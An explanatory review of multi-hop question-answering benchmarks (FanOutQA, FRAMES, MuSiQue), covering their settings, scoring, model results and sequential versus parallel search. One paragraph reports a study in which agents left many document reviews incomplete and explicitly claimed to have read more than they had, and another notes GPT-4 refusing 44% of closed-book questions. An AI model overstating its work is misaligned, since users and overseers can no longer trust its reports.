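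Zhu and colleagues defined three settings, which they expected to get progressively easier. In the closed-book setting, the model answers without looking anything up. In the open-book setting, it can search the saved copy of Wikipedia over any number of rounds. In the evidence-provided setting, it receives the articles cited in the decomposition.

The open-book search tool was basic by current standards. The model supplied an article's title and received text from it, or a list of similar titles if there was no exact match. A program cut the article into pieces of 1,024 characters, ranked them by keyword matching and returned the best ones, up to half of the model's context window. Two long articles could therefore fill the window. In the evidence-provided setting, the same program selected as many pieces as would fit.

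Researchers can tell some kinds of failure apart by comparing the three settings. If a model does well when given the articles but badly when it has to search, it probably has trouble finding or keeping track of the evidence. If it also does badly when given the articles, it has trouble reading and combining them. This comparison works only if all the articles fit into the context window, which they usually didn't in 2024.

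In all three settings, the prompt gives the date as 20 November 2023, and some answers depend on it. One question asks for the ages of the five most followed people on Instagram, and the reference answer gives Cristiano Ronaldo's age as 38. An agent that searches the live web in late 2026 would find his correct current age, 41, and the scorer would mark it wrong.

### Loose and strict accuracy

The main scores check whether the strings in the reference answer occur anywhere in the model's answer. Before the comparison, a program reduces words to their dictionary form and removes punctuation and common words such as "the". If R is the list of reference strings and g is the model's answer, then

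loose(R, g) = (number of strings in R that occur in g) / (number of strings in R)

strict(R, g) = 1 if loose(R, g) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

Loose accuracy gives partial credit, whereas strict accuracy requires every string. The published scores are averages over all questions.

Suppose a model names the right four universities and gives the correct numbers for Brown (11) and Cornell (62), but wrongly credits Dartmouth with 5 laureates and Columbia with 87. If R contains only the four numbers, the answer gets a loose score of 2/4, or 0.5, and a strict score of 0.

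If the university names also count as reference strings, R has eight strings, the answer contains six of them, and its loose score rises to 0.75. The paper's definition of R does not specify whether they count. This ambiguity affects much of the dataset, because most development answers pair each item with a value, as *PEEK* notes.

The choice of whether to count names matters most for closed-book scores. A model that remembers which universities have the smallest endowments but gets every laureate number wrong would score 0.5 if names count and 0 if they don't. When the question names the items, as in the students' example about New York and Los Angeles, a model could earn half the marks by repeating them. This makes loose closed-book scores hard to interpret as a measure of what a model knows.

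Zhu and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer leaves out part of the reference answer, adds to it, matches it or contradicts it. Answers that match or that add consistent facts score 1, and all others score 0, including those that are correct but incomplete. The table compares the scores for four answers to the Ivy League question, assuming that the judge follows its instructions.

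| Answer | Loose, numbers only | Loose, names and numbers | Strict | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right universities, two numbers right | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Brown and Cornell, both numbers right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right universities, no number right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right universities, the four right numbers in the wrong order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of string matching, which checks whether "11" occurs in the answer but not whether it belongs to Brown. Taken literally, the formula also matches short numbers inside longer ones, such as Dartmouth's "3" in Columbia's "103".

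Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their scores favour recall over precision. For example, a model could list all eight Ivy League universities with their laureates, without working out which four have the smallest endowments, and still get full marks for loose and strict accuracy.

FanOutQA also reports ROUGE, which measures overlap in words and phrases and penalises extra text, and BLEURT, a trained model that estimates how similar two texts are. Neither reliably measures correctness here. People searching Wikipedia scored lower on BLEURT than any of the seven models did closed-book, although the people's answers were much more accurate.

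### Why search lowered many scores in 2024

Each cell in the next table gives loose accuracy first and the judge's score second, both in percent.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Closed-book | Open-book | Evidence-provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 4,096 | 44.0 / 12.0 | 39.0 / 10.8 | 51.4 / 16.2 |
| GPT-4 | 8,096 | 35.5 / 14.9 | 31.5 / 16.4 | 54.6 / 30.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16,384 | 39.8 / 14.5 | 15.5 / 7.6 | 51.7 / 24.3 |
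| Mistral-7B | 32,768 | 42.7 / 10.2 | – | 54.0 / 20.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32,768 | 47.0 / 18.6 | 39.6 / 14.8 | 57.6 / 28.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 128,000 | 46.0 / 19.9 | 47.0 / 26.2 | 62.8 / 41.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 34.1 / 11.0 | 47.1 / 21.8 | 65.3 / 47.0 |

Without documents, the models mostly made plausible mistakes. Asked which of the five best-selling video games has no physical combat, GPT-4-turbo answered "Minecraft" instead of "Tetris". GPT-4 scored low in this closed-book setting partly because it refused to answer 44% of the questions, often citing a lack of current data.

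Four of the six models that could use the Wikipedia search tool had a lower loose accuracy with it than without it, and GPT-3.5-turbo lost more than half of its score. Only GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1, the two models with the largest context windows, improved. On the judge's scores, GPT-4 improved as well. The seventh model, Mistral-7B, got stuck in endless loops when it tried to search.

Zhu and colleagues found that after several searches, the retrieved text pushed the question out of the context window, so the model summarised the last passage instead of answering. Across models, context window size correlated with the judge's score (r² = 0.558), which means that differences in window size can account for about 56% of the variation in scores. The correlation was stronger in the evidence-provided setting (r² = 0.782).

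These figures come from only six and seven models, and the two with the largest windows were also among the most capable of their time. A larger window also did not always go with a better score. Mistral-7B's window was four times the size of GPT-4's, but with the evidence supplied, the judge scored Mistral-7B at 20.2% and GPT-4 at 30.4%.

A better test is to vary the context window of the same model, so the team repeated the experiment with every window cut to 4,096 tokens. With the evidence supplied, Claude 2.1's judged accuracy fell from 47.0% to 18.9% and GPT-4-turbo's from 41.3% to 25.0%. These large drops show that both models had been using the extra text.

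The open-book results are less clear. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-turbo again did worse with a smaller window, but Mixtral's loose accuracy rose from 39.6% to 45.8%, possibly because it had to find the answers in less retrieved text. LLaMA 2's rose from 39.0% to 42.3% even though its window was 4,096 tokens in both runs, so differences of a few points between open-book runs may mean little.

In another experiment, the team repeated the question after every search to keep it in the context window. GPT-4 then lost earlier search results instead. Searching for them again pushed out other results, which it then searched for too. It exceeded the team's five-minute limit on 33.1% of questions. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral did not improve significantly, and Mixtral's loose accuracy of 46.5% was still about the same as its closed-book score.

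The problem was therefore storage. An agent answering a fan-out question must keep every item's value until it writes the answer, but the models of 2024 kept the raw text of every article they had opened. An agent that wrote down "Brown: 11" and discarded the article would have needed very little space.

### Three scores for the same human answers

Fourteen volunteers answered ten test questions each, using Wikipedia's search but no other search engine. They took 5 to 15 minutes per question. Their loose accuracy was 68.5%, the judge accepted 45.2% of their answers, and their accuracy was 84.7% when the researchers marked the answers by hand.

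The three figures differ because each scoring method handles wording and incomplete answers differently. Loose accuracy gives partial credit but rejects misspellings and equivalent expressions, such as "two" for "2" or "1000 billion" for "1 trillion". The volunteers were especially likely to lose marks this way because they had been told that a person would judge their answers and that the format didn't matter. The judge is more tolerant of wording but gives no credit for four correct items out of five. When marking by hand, the researchers accepted different wording and gave partial credit. Zhu and colleagues treat 84.7% as an upper bound for human performance.

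The paper's introduction compares this figure of about 85% with model scores below 50%. This exaggerates the gap, because only the human answers were marked by hand. People scored 68.5% on loose accuracy and 45.2% on judged accuracy, compared with 47.1% and 26.2% for the best open-book model. When Claude 2.1 was given the articles, its judged accuracy was 47.0%, slightly higher than that of the people, who had to find the articles themselves. The human baseline is also based on only 140 answers.

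Zhu and colleagues mention other limits. The benchmark covers only English Wikipedia and tests only the gathering of facts that have a single correct answer. It leaves out fan-out tasks such as planning a trip, which require judgements about quality that are much harder to score. Using GPT-4 as a judge could also become too expensive with many thousands of answers.

### What longer context windows have changed

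Current models have much larger context windows. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight models with windows of 500,000 to about 1.05 million tokens. Even the smallest window is almost three times as large as the evidence for an average FanOutQA question. For most questions, an agent can now keep the question and its earlier results in context.

Putting the articles in the prompt improves the answers but does not make them complete. *When Thoughts Meet Facts* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. The models had F1 scores of about 47 to 49 from memory alone, and between 63 and 66 with the relevant articles in the prompt. Adding reusable outlines of how to reason through similar questions raised the scores to between 69 and 72. But the researchers cut the articles to 128,000 tokens in total, and the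 average question needs more than that, so some of the missing answers were probably not in the prompt.

Jeong and colleagues also tested retrieval, using a single keyword search to select five articles from a collection of 2,142. The F1 score was 26.6, far below what the models achieved without documents. Retrieval had also lowered the score in 2024, but the cause must have been different, because five articles easily fit into the context window. Every FanOutQA question needs at least five articles, so one search that returns five will almost always miss some. A model that relies on the retrieved text may leave out facts it could have given from memory.

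Agents that search repeatedly do much better. *AtlasNav* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the 310 development questions to compare three ways of giving an agent access to a collection of 1,594 documents. Loose accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 81.4%, compared with 68.5% for people in 2024. The comparison favours the agents, which searched a small collection instead of all of Wikipedia, and the questions came from a different part of the dataset. Even so, the agents did much better than the best open-book model of 2024, which scored 47.1%.

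Strict accuracy was much lower, between 39.4% and 44.2%, so the agents usually found most of the answer but gave all of it less than half the time. Occasional misses may explain this, based on the same pᵏ calculation that the MuSiQue team applied to hops. If the probability p of getting each item right is 0.81, an agent will get everything right in about 43% of answers with four items and about 35% with five.

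Guo and colleagues conclude that the difficulty has moved from finding the evidence to collecting and combining many items. The results from their best-scoring set-up largely support this. The agent's search results included all the necessary documents for about 94% of questions, and the agent opened all of them for about 71%. It gave a complete answer to only 44%, so on at least 27% of questions it opened every necessary document but the scorer still marked its answer incomplete. Some of these answers may have been correct but worded differently from the reference, as with the human volunteers. On the 29% of questions where the agent left a necessary document unopened, the problem arose before any combining, because the agent stopped reading too soon.

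Agents also overstate how much they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* gave agents collections of files with relevant evidence spread across many of them, and asked for a one-page brief. Two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Fable, left 128 reviews incomplete, and in 87 of these they explicitly claimed to have done more than they had. These tasks require the same thoroughness as FanOutQA questions. Even with a context window large enough for every article on its list, an agent still has to open each one and notice when an item is missing.

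## FRAMES and questions that combine retrieval with calculation (September 2024)

*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRAMES (Factuality, Retrieval, And reasoning MEasurement Set), a benchmark of 824 questions based on Wikipedia. Many of the answers do not appear in any article, so an agent has to look up several facts and work out the answer from them, for example by calculating the number of years between two events.

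### Three abilities in one question

The three abilities in the name are giving true answers, finding the right sources and drawing conclusions from them. Older benchmarks mostly tested these separately. TruthfulQA, for example, checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, while GSM8K consists of school maths problems that already contain every number the model needs. Krishna and colleagues wanted questions that required all three abilities at once, which is closer to how people use search systems. They compared FRAMES with eleven other datasets and classed MuSiQue as testing factuality and reasoning but not retrieval, presumably because it supplies the paragraphs. The comparison leaves out FanOutQA, which had tested models with a search tool seven months earlier.

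One question in the published dataset, *frames benchmark*, asks where a "Bronte tower" would rank among New York's tallest buildings if its height in feet equaled the library classification number of the book Charlotte Brontë published in 1847. To reach the answer, 37th, an agent has to identify *Jane Eyre*, find its number, and compare that number with a list of building heights.

If an agent gives a different rank, the score does not show whether it picked the wrong book, failed to find the list or miscounted. Krishna and colleagues therefore also tested models that were given the right articles, as the FanOutQA team had done.

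### From model-written to human-written questions

The team first tried having a language model write the questions, hoping to avoid the cost of human writers. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, extracts from several Wikipedia articles and asked for questions that needed all of them. The prompt suggested joining the facts with phrases such as "in relation to" and "compared to". The model also had to list what it had taken from each article.

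More than 30% of the questions and answers the language model wrote contained hallucinations, or made-up information. The model also had trouble writing questions that strictly needed more than four articles. Even the sample question in the prompt was faulty. It asks for a ground-dwelling bird of the family Ardeidae that died out around 1690, and the answer given is "Dodo". Ardeidae are herons, but the dodo was a kind of pigeon. The question also doesn't need several articles, because an article about the dodo would cover its family, extinction and way of life.

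The researchers removed the hallucinated questions by hand and gave the rest to the same model, which answered only about 32% correctly. The instructions could therefore produce hard questions, but the questions needed a lot of checking. The team gave the core of the instructions to experienced human question writers instead.

Later benchmarks have returned to automatic generation with tighter controls. *DRBENCHER* (2026) builds questions from a database of facts and stores the code that calculates each answer, and two people check every question. Of the errors they found, 35% came from wrong or outdated data, 28% from ambiguous descriptions, and 22% from hallucination.

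### What the writers produced

The instructions asked for trivia-style questions that combined information from several Wikipedia articles and had a single short answer. They contrasted "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the river that flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They encouraged but did not require five kinds of harder reasoning.

For each question, the writers recorded the answer, the Wikipedia articles needed and the kinds of reasoning involved. About 36% of questions need two articles, 35% need three, 16% need four, and the remaining 13% or so need between five and 15. FanOutQA questions need at least five articles, so most FRAMES questions involve much less reading. In the version distributed by EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, the average prompt with the articles supplied has about 68,000 characters, or roughly 17,000 tokens.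 That is a tenth of the evidence for an average FanOutQA question.

The number of articles is only a rough guide to the number of hops. One question asks which former or future Arsenal footballer made at least 15 assists in the Spanish league in 2010–11. Its listed articles include one on Mesut Özil, the answer, and others on Lionel Messi and Dani Alves, presumably because a reader has to rule them out. In other questions, one article supplies two of the facts needed.

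FRAMES also does not break its questions into written sub-questions, so it does not record which hops depend on which. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model infer a chain of steps from the linked articles.

### The five reasoning types

Writers could give a question more than one label. The last column of the table gives the label counts for the first 34 questions in the dataset.

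| Label | What the question requires | Example | Questions with the label, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple constraints | Finding the one thing that meets several conditions | An airport near the point where the highways US-52 and I-95 cross | 25 |
| Numerical reasoning | Counting, comparing or calculating | How many times faster the second-fastest bird in the Americas is than the fastest human | 17 |
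| Tabular reasoning | Reading a table or the summary box of an article | The runs scored by the West Indies vice-captain at the 1983 cricket World Cup | 16 |
| Temporal reasoning | Working with dates and the order of events | The winner of the costume design Oscar 16 years before Leonardo DiCaprio's award for best actor | 14 |
| Post-processing | Changing the form of a result | The year five years after the founding of North America's largest country, in Roman numerals | 3 |

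In the last example, the agent has to find the year of Canada's founding, 1867, add five and write 1872 as MDCCCLXXII.

Krishna and colleagues report a share of about 36% for multiple constraints and 20% for numerical reasoning, with smaller shares for the other three types. These appear to be shares of all labels, not of all questions. In the first 34 questions, which have 75 labels, multiple constraints makes up 33% of labels but applies to 74% of questions, and numerical reasoning makes up 23% of labels but applies to 50% of questions. If the rest of the dataset is similar, about half of all FRAMES questions involve counting, comparing or calculating.

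The writers also used the label "multiple constraints" more broadly than its definition suggests. It is the only label on a question that requires sequential hops from a Norwegian metal band's third album to a record label, then to another band and finally to that band's singer. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the label how an agent has to search.

Calculation makes the scoring stricter than in FanOutQA. One FRAMES question requires the combined 1990 population of all Oklahoma cities with at least 100,000 residents in 2020. Four cities qualify, and their 1990 populations add up to 950,135. An agent that misses one city gets the total wrong and scores nothing, whereas under FanOutQA's scoring it would earn partial credit for listing the other three populations.

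### The Punxsutawney Phil question

Krishna and colleagues show how retrieval and calculation combine with a question about Punxsutawney Phil, a Pennsylvania groundhog that by tradition predicts the weather each Groundhog Day, 2 February. According to legend, the same animal has done this since the nineteenth century. The question asks how many years earlier Phil would have to be "canonically alive" to make a prediction in the same state as the "US capitol".

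The dataset lists two articles, one on Phil and one on the United States Capitol. An agent needs three facts from them.

| Step | Where the agent finds it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the state where Phil makes predictions | Article on Phil | Pennsylvania |
| Find the year the event formally began | Article on Phil | 1887 |
| Find when the capital was last in that state | Article on the Capitol | 1800, when Congress moved from Philadelphia to Washington |
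| Subtract | No source | 1887 − 1800 = 87 |

Congress first met in Washington in November 1800, so Philadelphia was still the capital on Groundhog Day that year. The reference answer is 87.

The search is easy because the question names both subjects, so an agent can look up both articles in the same round. Interpreting "capitol" is harder. The agent has to read it as the seat of government and realise that this used to be outside Washington, since the present building has always stood in Washington and therefore never in a state.

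An agent that retrieves both articles can still answer incorrectly if it chooses the wrong dates. Philadelphia became the capital in 1790, and subtracting that year would give 97. The article on Phil also has a table of past predictions that starts in 1886, and using that year would give 86.

### Quality checks

Three months after collecting the questions, the team had annotators recheck whether each answer was correct and supported by the linked articles. They discarded 5.5% of the questions because the answers were no longer true.

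Annotators added dates to other questions whose answers could change. One question, which now begins "As of August 1, 2024", asks which country held the football World Cup when a London club last won the Champions League. The answer is France, which won the World Cup in 2018 and still held it when Chelsea won the Champions League in 2021. An added date fixes the correct answer, but an agent that searches the live web may find only newer information, as with FanOutQA.

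The team also removed yes-or-no questions, since a model that guessed would get half of them right. Some of the remaining answers are fairly easy to guess. To work out the answer to one question, a model has to link a mine in Madagascar to titanium, identify the chemist who discovered it, and name the major US holiday that falls on his birthday. The answer, Christmas, is fairly easy to guess because there are only a few major holidays.

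### Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without the right articles

In 2024, Krishna and colleagues tested several models with a single call per question. In the closed-book setting, the model received only the question. In two other settings, a program searched a saved copy of Wikipedia using the question as the query and added the top two or four articles to the prompt. It ranked the articles with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives more weight to rare words. In the "oracle" setting, the model received all the articles that the question writer had listed. The table shows the share of correct answers.

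| Setting | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No articles | 0.408 | 0.263 |
| Two retrieved articles | 0.452 | 0.288 |
| Four retrieved articles | 0.474 | 0.315 |
| All the right articles | 0.729 | 0.665 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered two in five questions from memory. Without any articles, it scored 14.5 points higher than Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, but when both had the right articles, the gap was only 6.4 points. Much of Pro's lead without articles therefore probably came from knowing more facts.

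A single search added only a few points because it rarely found the right articles. Evidence coverage, the share of the listed articles that the search returned, was 0.12 when the search returned two articles and 0.15 when it returned four. Given how many articles the questions need, a perfect search could have reached about 0.7 with two articles and more than 0.9 with four.

The saved copy of Wikipedia was also too old for some questions. Krishna and colleagues used a version from 1 June 2023, more than a year before the date that appears in many of the questions. One question compares the ages at which the boxers Mike Tyson and Tyson Fury first lost a professional fight. Fury was unbeaten until May 2024, so no search of that copy could have found the answer.

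Gemini 1.5 Pro got 27% of the questions wrong even when it was given all the right articles. About 80% of these errors were on questions that involved numbers, tables or post-processing. This may partly reflect how common such questions are, since 24 of the first 34 in the dataset (71%) have at least one of those three labels. But Krishna and colleagues also calculated accuracy for each type separately, and the model scored lowest on these types, so they do seem to have been harder for it.

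Models have since become better at handling tables and arithmetic. Tao and colleagues gave three current models the source articles for 81 selected FRAMES questions, and the models answered 97.5% to 98.8% correctly. The selection may have favoured clearer questions, but the 2024 model's difficulties no longer reliably indicate what models can do.

### The multi-step procedure

Since one search found so few of the right articles, Krishna and colleagues next let the model search repeatedly. The procedure has three settings: k, the number of queries in each round; n, the number of rounds; and n_docs, the number of articles that each query returns. It works as follows:

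1. Start with a context C that contains only the question.
2. Have the model write a search query based on C.
3. Retrieve the n_docs articles with the highest BM25 scores for that query.
4. Add the articles that are not already in C.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the round has used k queries, and run n such rounds.
6. Have the model answer the question from everything in C.

If D is the set of articles that a query returns, step 4 is

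C ← C ∪ (D \ C),

where D \ C means the articles in D that C does not yet contain. An article that several queries return therefore takes up space only once.

The best result came from the setting (k, n, n_docs) = (5, 5, 10). This allows

5 × 5 = 25 queries and at most 25 × 10 = 250 articles.

The number of distinct articles is lower if queries return some of the same ones. Even 100 articles would be far more than most questions need, so the model had to find a few useful pages among many irrelevant ones. If the retrieved articles were about as long as those the question writers listed, 250 of them would come to more than a million tokens, which few models in 2024 could take in.

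The printed algorithm and the accompanying description imply different numbers of model calls. In the algorithm, the model writes one query at a time, and the results enter the context before it writes the next. Taken literally, this requires 26 calls, 25 to write the queries and one to answer. But Krishna and colleagues count only six sequential calls, five for retrieval and one for the final answer, and they describe an instruction to generate k queries. Both statements make sense if the model writes all five queries for a round in one call, and a program then runs them and adds the results to the context.

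On this reading, the queries within a round run in parallel, so none can use a name that another finds, but queries in the next round can. Five rounds are therefore enough for a chain of five hops if each round finds the next name. Under the literal reading, the same 25 queries could follow a chain of 25 hops.

The procedure is only partly adaptive. The model chooses what to ask, but the settings determine how many queries it sends and when it stops. Even if the first round found both articles for the Punxsutawney Phil question, the model would still have to write 20 more queries.

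Krishna and colleagues used BM25 on a saved copy of Wikipedia instead of an online search engine so that other researchers could repeat the experiment. This also kept the search tool constant, which made it easier to attribute a better score to better queries.

### Why repeated search stalled, and what planning changed

Without further instructions, five rounds of search, with five queries per round and two articles per query, raised accuracy only from about 0.45 to about 0.52. Krishna and colleagues found that the queries were too similar and that a model often failed to correct itself after starting in the wrong direction.

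Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in the conference version of the paper. The task is to find the middle name of the US president who died on the same day of the year as the novelist Virginia Woolf. Woolf died on 28 March 1941 and Dwight David Eisenhower on 28 March 1969, so the answer is "David".

The model began with sensible searches for Woolf's date of death and then for presidents who died on March 28. But its fifth query, "Presidents who died in office", added a condition that is not in the question and that rules out Eisenhower, who died eight years after leaving office. The remaining six queries were all about Franklin D. Roosevelt, who died in office on 12 April 1945, and three of them were about his death.

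This is a failure of adaptive search. The model carried the date from one query to the next, as a sequential question requires, but did not drop a candidate that the evidence contradicted. One of the articles listed for the question ranks presidents by date of death, so one successful lookup would have been enough to identify Eisenhower.

Krishna and colleagues then added a few examples of good query sequences to the instructions and told the model to think step by step and not to repeat queries. On the Woolf question, examples that encouraged varied searches led the model to consider other presidents and find Eisenhower. In many cases that were more complicated, the new instructions did not help significantly.

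With the new planning instructions, accuracy reached 0.66 after five rounds, closing almost four fifths of the gap between the closed-book score (0.408) and the score with all the right articles (0.729). The increase from 0.52 to 0.66 was partly due to retrieving more articles. The run that scored 0.52 retrieved two articles per query and the run that scored 0.66 retrieved ten, which raised the maximum number of articles from 50 to 250. Krishna and colleagues also compared both sets of instructions with ten articles per query. The planning instructions gave better results on every reasoning type, so they did help, although probably by less than 14 points.

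On numerical questions, the model with planning instructions outperformed the model that was given all the right articles. The oracle score is therefore not a strict upper limit, although Krishna and colleagues describe it as one. The instruction to think step by step may have helped with the arithmetic, or the search may have found useful articles that the question writers had not listed.

### The model judge and the risk of contamination

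Exact match would work badly on FRAMES because many reference answers contain extra words. The reference answer to one question about a number of years is "98 Years (Arlington, TX & Rubik's Cube)", so exact match would reject "98". Krishna and colleagues instead used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge, asking it whether the response contains the meaning and vital facts of the reference.

When the team compared the judge with human graders, the two agreed on 96% of answers. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

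κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.889, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.64. The judge was therefore much better than chance, but small differences between scores still need caution. If the judge disagrees with people on 4% of answers, it would differ on about 33 of the 824 questions, while going from two retrieved articles to four changed Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by only about 18 questions. The judge also checks whether the response contains the reference answer, so a response that names several candidates might pass.

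Krishna and colleagues warn that contamination could inflate scores, because models may have seen the relevant information during training. They tried to reduce this risk by writing questions that require more than recalling a fact. A model that saw both articles for the Punxsutawney Phil question in training still has to choose the right years and subtract them. But it can do this without searching, and Tao and colleagues found that current models usually answer correctly even without the evidence for one step.

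Models trained after September 2024 may also have had the answers themselves in their training data. FanOutQA withholds the answers to its test questions, but the public FRAMES dataset lists the answer "87" next to the question about Phil.

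## How the three benchmarks differ in sequential and parallel hops

A common summary is that MuSiQue tests sequential hops, FanOutQA tests parallel hops and FRAMES tests both. The table compares them in more detail.

| | MuSiQue | FanOutQA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hops per question | 2 to 4 | 7 on average | Not recorded, but each question needs 2 to 15 articles |
| Typical depth | 2 or 3 | 2 | Varies, not recorded |
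| Typical width | 1 | About 6 | Varies, not recorded |
| Form of the answer | A name, date or short phrase | Usually a value for each item on a list | A name, number or short phrase |
| Public information about the path | The full graph, with a sub-question, an answer and a paragraph for each hop | Full decompositions for the 310 development questions, only article links for the 724 test questions | A list of articles and the reasoning types |
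| Original source of evidence | 20 supplied paragraphs | English Wikipedia as of 20 November 2023 | Wikipedia articles that the question writers listed |

Most MuSiQue questions have only sequential hops, but about one in seven has parallel hops. FanOutQA questions usually combine the two, because an agent has to find a list before it can look up anything in parallel. FRAMES also contains both kinds of hop, but the published data don't show which questions contain which.

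### MuSiQue questions that branch

The identifier of every MuSiQue question starts with a code for the shape of its graph. Bänziger and colleagues needed pure chains for an experiment, so they kept only the development questions with the codes 2hop, 3hop1 and 4hop1. The remaining codes, 3hop2, 4hop2 and 4hop3, therefore mark the three shapes that branch.

A collection called *router dataset* includes some MuSiQue development questions with their original identifiers, which help match these codes to the shapes. Its 3hop2 question asks when the team employing Ronnie Morris last beat the winner of the 1894–95 FA Cup. An agent has to identify both teams, in either order, before it can look up the match. Its 4hop2 question asks who runs the school system in a country on the boundary between two others. The agent first identifies those two countries, then the one on the boundary, and then the body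 that runs its schools. If 4hop2 always has this shape, 4hop3 must be the one where a chain of two hops and a separate hop meet at the last hop. One example doesn't prove that it does, but both shapes have a depth of three and a width of two, so the following counts are the same either way.

| Code | Shape | Development questions | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2hop | Chain | 1,252 | 2 | 1 |
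| 3hop1 | Chain | 568 | 3 | 1 |
| 3hop2 | Two separate hops lead to the last | 192 | 2 | 2 |
| 4hop1 | Chain | 246 | 4 | 1 |
| 4hop2 and 4hop3 | Two branches meet at the third or the last hop | 159 | 3 | 2 |

MuSiQue is mostly sequential, but most of its chains are short. Of its 2,417 questions, 351 (14.5%) branch. Branching is more common in longer questions, occurring in 25% of those with three hops and 39% of those with four. About 60% of all questions have a depth of two, 30% have a depth of three, and 10% have a depth of four.

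Because the McDonaldization question branches, an agent can answer it in two rounds, identifying McDonald's and England in the first and finding the opening date, 1974, in the second. The Billy Giles question also has three hops but takes three rounds. An agent that can send only one query at a time needs three rounds for either question. Grouping MuSiQue questions by their number of hops therefore mixes questions that parallel queries can speed up with questions that they can't.

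An agent can often recognise a branching question before it searches. Bänziger and colleagues point out that a branching question starts from two names, such as McDonaldization and Horndean, while a chain starts from one, such as Billy Giles.

### Lists and long chains in FanOutQA

The average FanOutQA question has seven hops. If one of them finds the list and the other six look up the items, the depth is two and the width is six. The depth is one only if the question names every item, as in the students' example about the populations of New York and Los Angeles. Such questions are probably rare in the dataset, because every question needs at least five articles and Zhu and colleagues asked the students for questions that were "not too long".

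Some FanOutQA questions are hardly parallel at all. One starts from the main cast of the sitcom *How I Met Your Mother* and ends with the area of a city. The students' decomposition has six steps:

1. Find the main actors. There are six.
2. Find which of them hosted the Academy Awards (Neil Patrick Harris).
3. Find his partner (David Burtka).
4. Find the university that Burtka attended (the University of Michigan).
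5. Find the city where the university is (Ann Arbor).
6. Find the area of the city (73.35 square kilometres).

Each step uses the answer to the one before, so the written decomposition has a depth of six and a width of one. No MuSiQue question is as deep. An agent could move only the second step, by fetching a list of Academy Awards hosts at the same time as the cast, and it would still need five rounds.

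The question is a chain only because of what the agent finds. It concerns "all partners" of the actors who hosted the awards, and only one of the six had hosted them. If two had, the search would have split into two chains after the second step. The number of queries to send at once therefore depends on the retrieved evidence. It also does in the students' example about women in the US cabinet, where an agent needs the list to know that it has to look up seven birthplaces. In the Billboard question, by contrast, the words "top five" specify the number, so an agent can prepare five slots in advance and check for empty ones before answering.

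### Calculations between and after lookups in FRAMES

FRAMES questions that need arithmetic can require different searches. In one, the lookups are sequential, with a calculation between them. The question mentions that Leonardo DiCaprio won an Oscar for best actor and asks who won the award for costume design sixteen years earlier. The agent finds that DiCaprio won at the 2016 ceremony, subtracts 16, and looks up the 2000 ceremony, where Lindy Hemming won for *Topsy-Turvy*. In a MuSiQue chain, by contrast, the agent usually copies a name from one result into the next query.

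The agent can also confuse the year of a ceremony with the year of the films it honours. Each ceremony honours films from the year before, so DiCaprio's 2016 award was for a film from 2015. If the agent subtracts 16 from 2016 but then looks for the best costume design in a film from 2000, it finds Janty Yates, who won for *Gladiator* at the 2001 ceremony. It makes this mistake even though every page it read was accurate.

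The other question asks how many times faster the second-fastest bird in the Americas is than the fastest human, rounded to the nearest whole number. The agent can look up the bird and the human at the same time because neither result affects the other query. The depth is one if a single page gives the bird's name and speed and another gives the human's. It is two if the agent has to identify the bird and the human before looking up their speeds. In either case, the division comes last, so a mistake in it can't affect any search. Rounding also makes the answer less sensitive to small errors. If the true ratio were 7.2, for example, the answer would still be 7 if one of the speeds were 3% too high.

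### Conditions that an agent can check in either order

When a question gives several conditions for one answer, an agent can search sequentially, by finding everything that meets one condition and then checking each candidate against the others. It can also search in parallel, by fetching a list for each condition at the same time and looking for a name that appears on all of them.

The number of lookups and rounds a question takes depends on how the agent searches. To find which *How I Met Your Mother* cast member hosted the Academy Awards, an agent could read the cast list and then each actor's article, which takes up to seven lookups in at least two rounds. It could also compare the cast list with the list of Academy Awards hosts, which takes two lookups that can be made in one round.

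The same method works on some MuSiQue chains. A two-hop question in *router dataset* asks which character the actor who played Barney on *How I Met Your Mother* plays in *Batman: Under the Red Hood*. The annotated graph is a chain with a depth of two, in which the agent identifies Neil Patrick Harris and then finds his role. But the question names both productions, so the agent can fetch both cast lists in one round, find Harris on each, and read off the answer, Nightwing. MuSiQue's filter doesn't rule this out because it tests whether a model can answer the later question without the earlier answer, not whether an agent can find the right page.

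Comparing lists is useful only if the lists exist and are reasonably short. One FRAMES question asks for an airport near where highways US-52 and I-95 cross. A list of all airports would help little. The agent does better to find the crossing first, in Florence, South Carolina, and then search for an airport there. It can still look up the two highways in parallel, so the best search combines sequential and parallel hops.

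Krishna and colleagues found some evidence that one search can cover several constraints at once. When they added the results of a single search to Gemini 1.5 Pro's prompt, its accuracy on questions with multiple constraints improved by about 8%. They attribute the gain to more relevant articles, which supply facts for each constraint. The search could find pages about anything named in the question, but it couldn't follow up on a name in the results.

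### What a failed lookup costs

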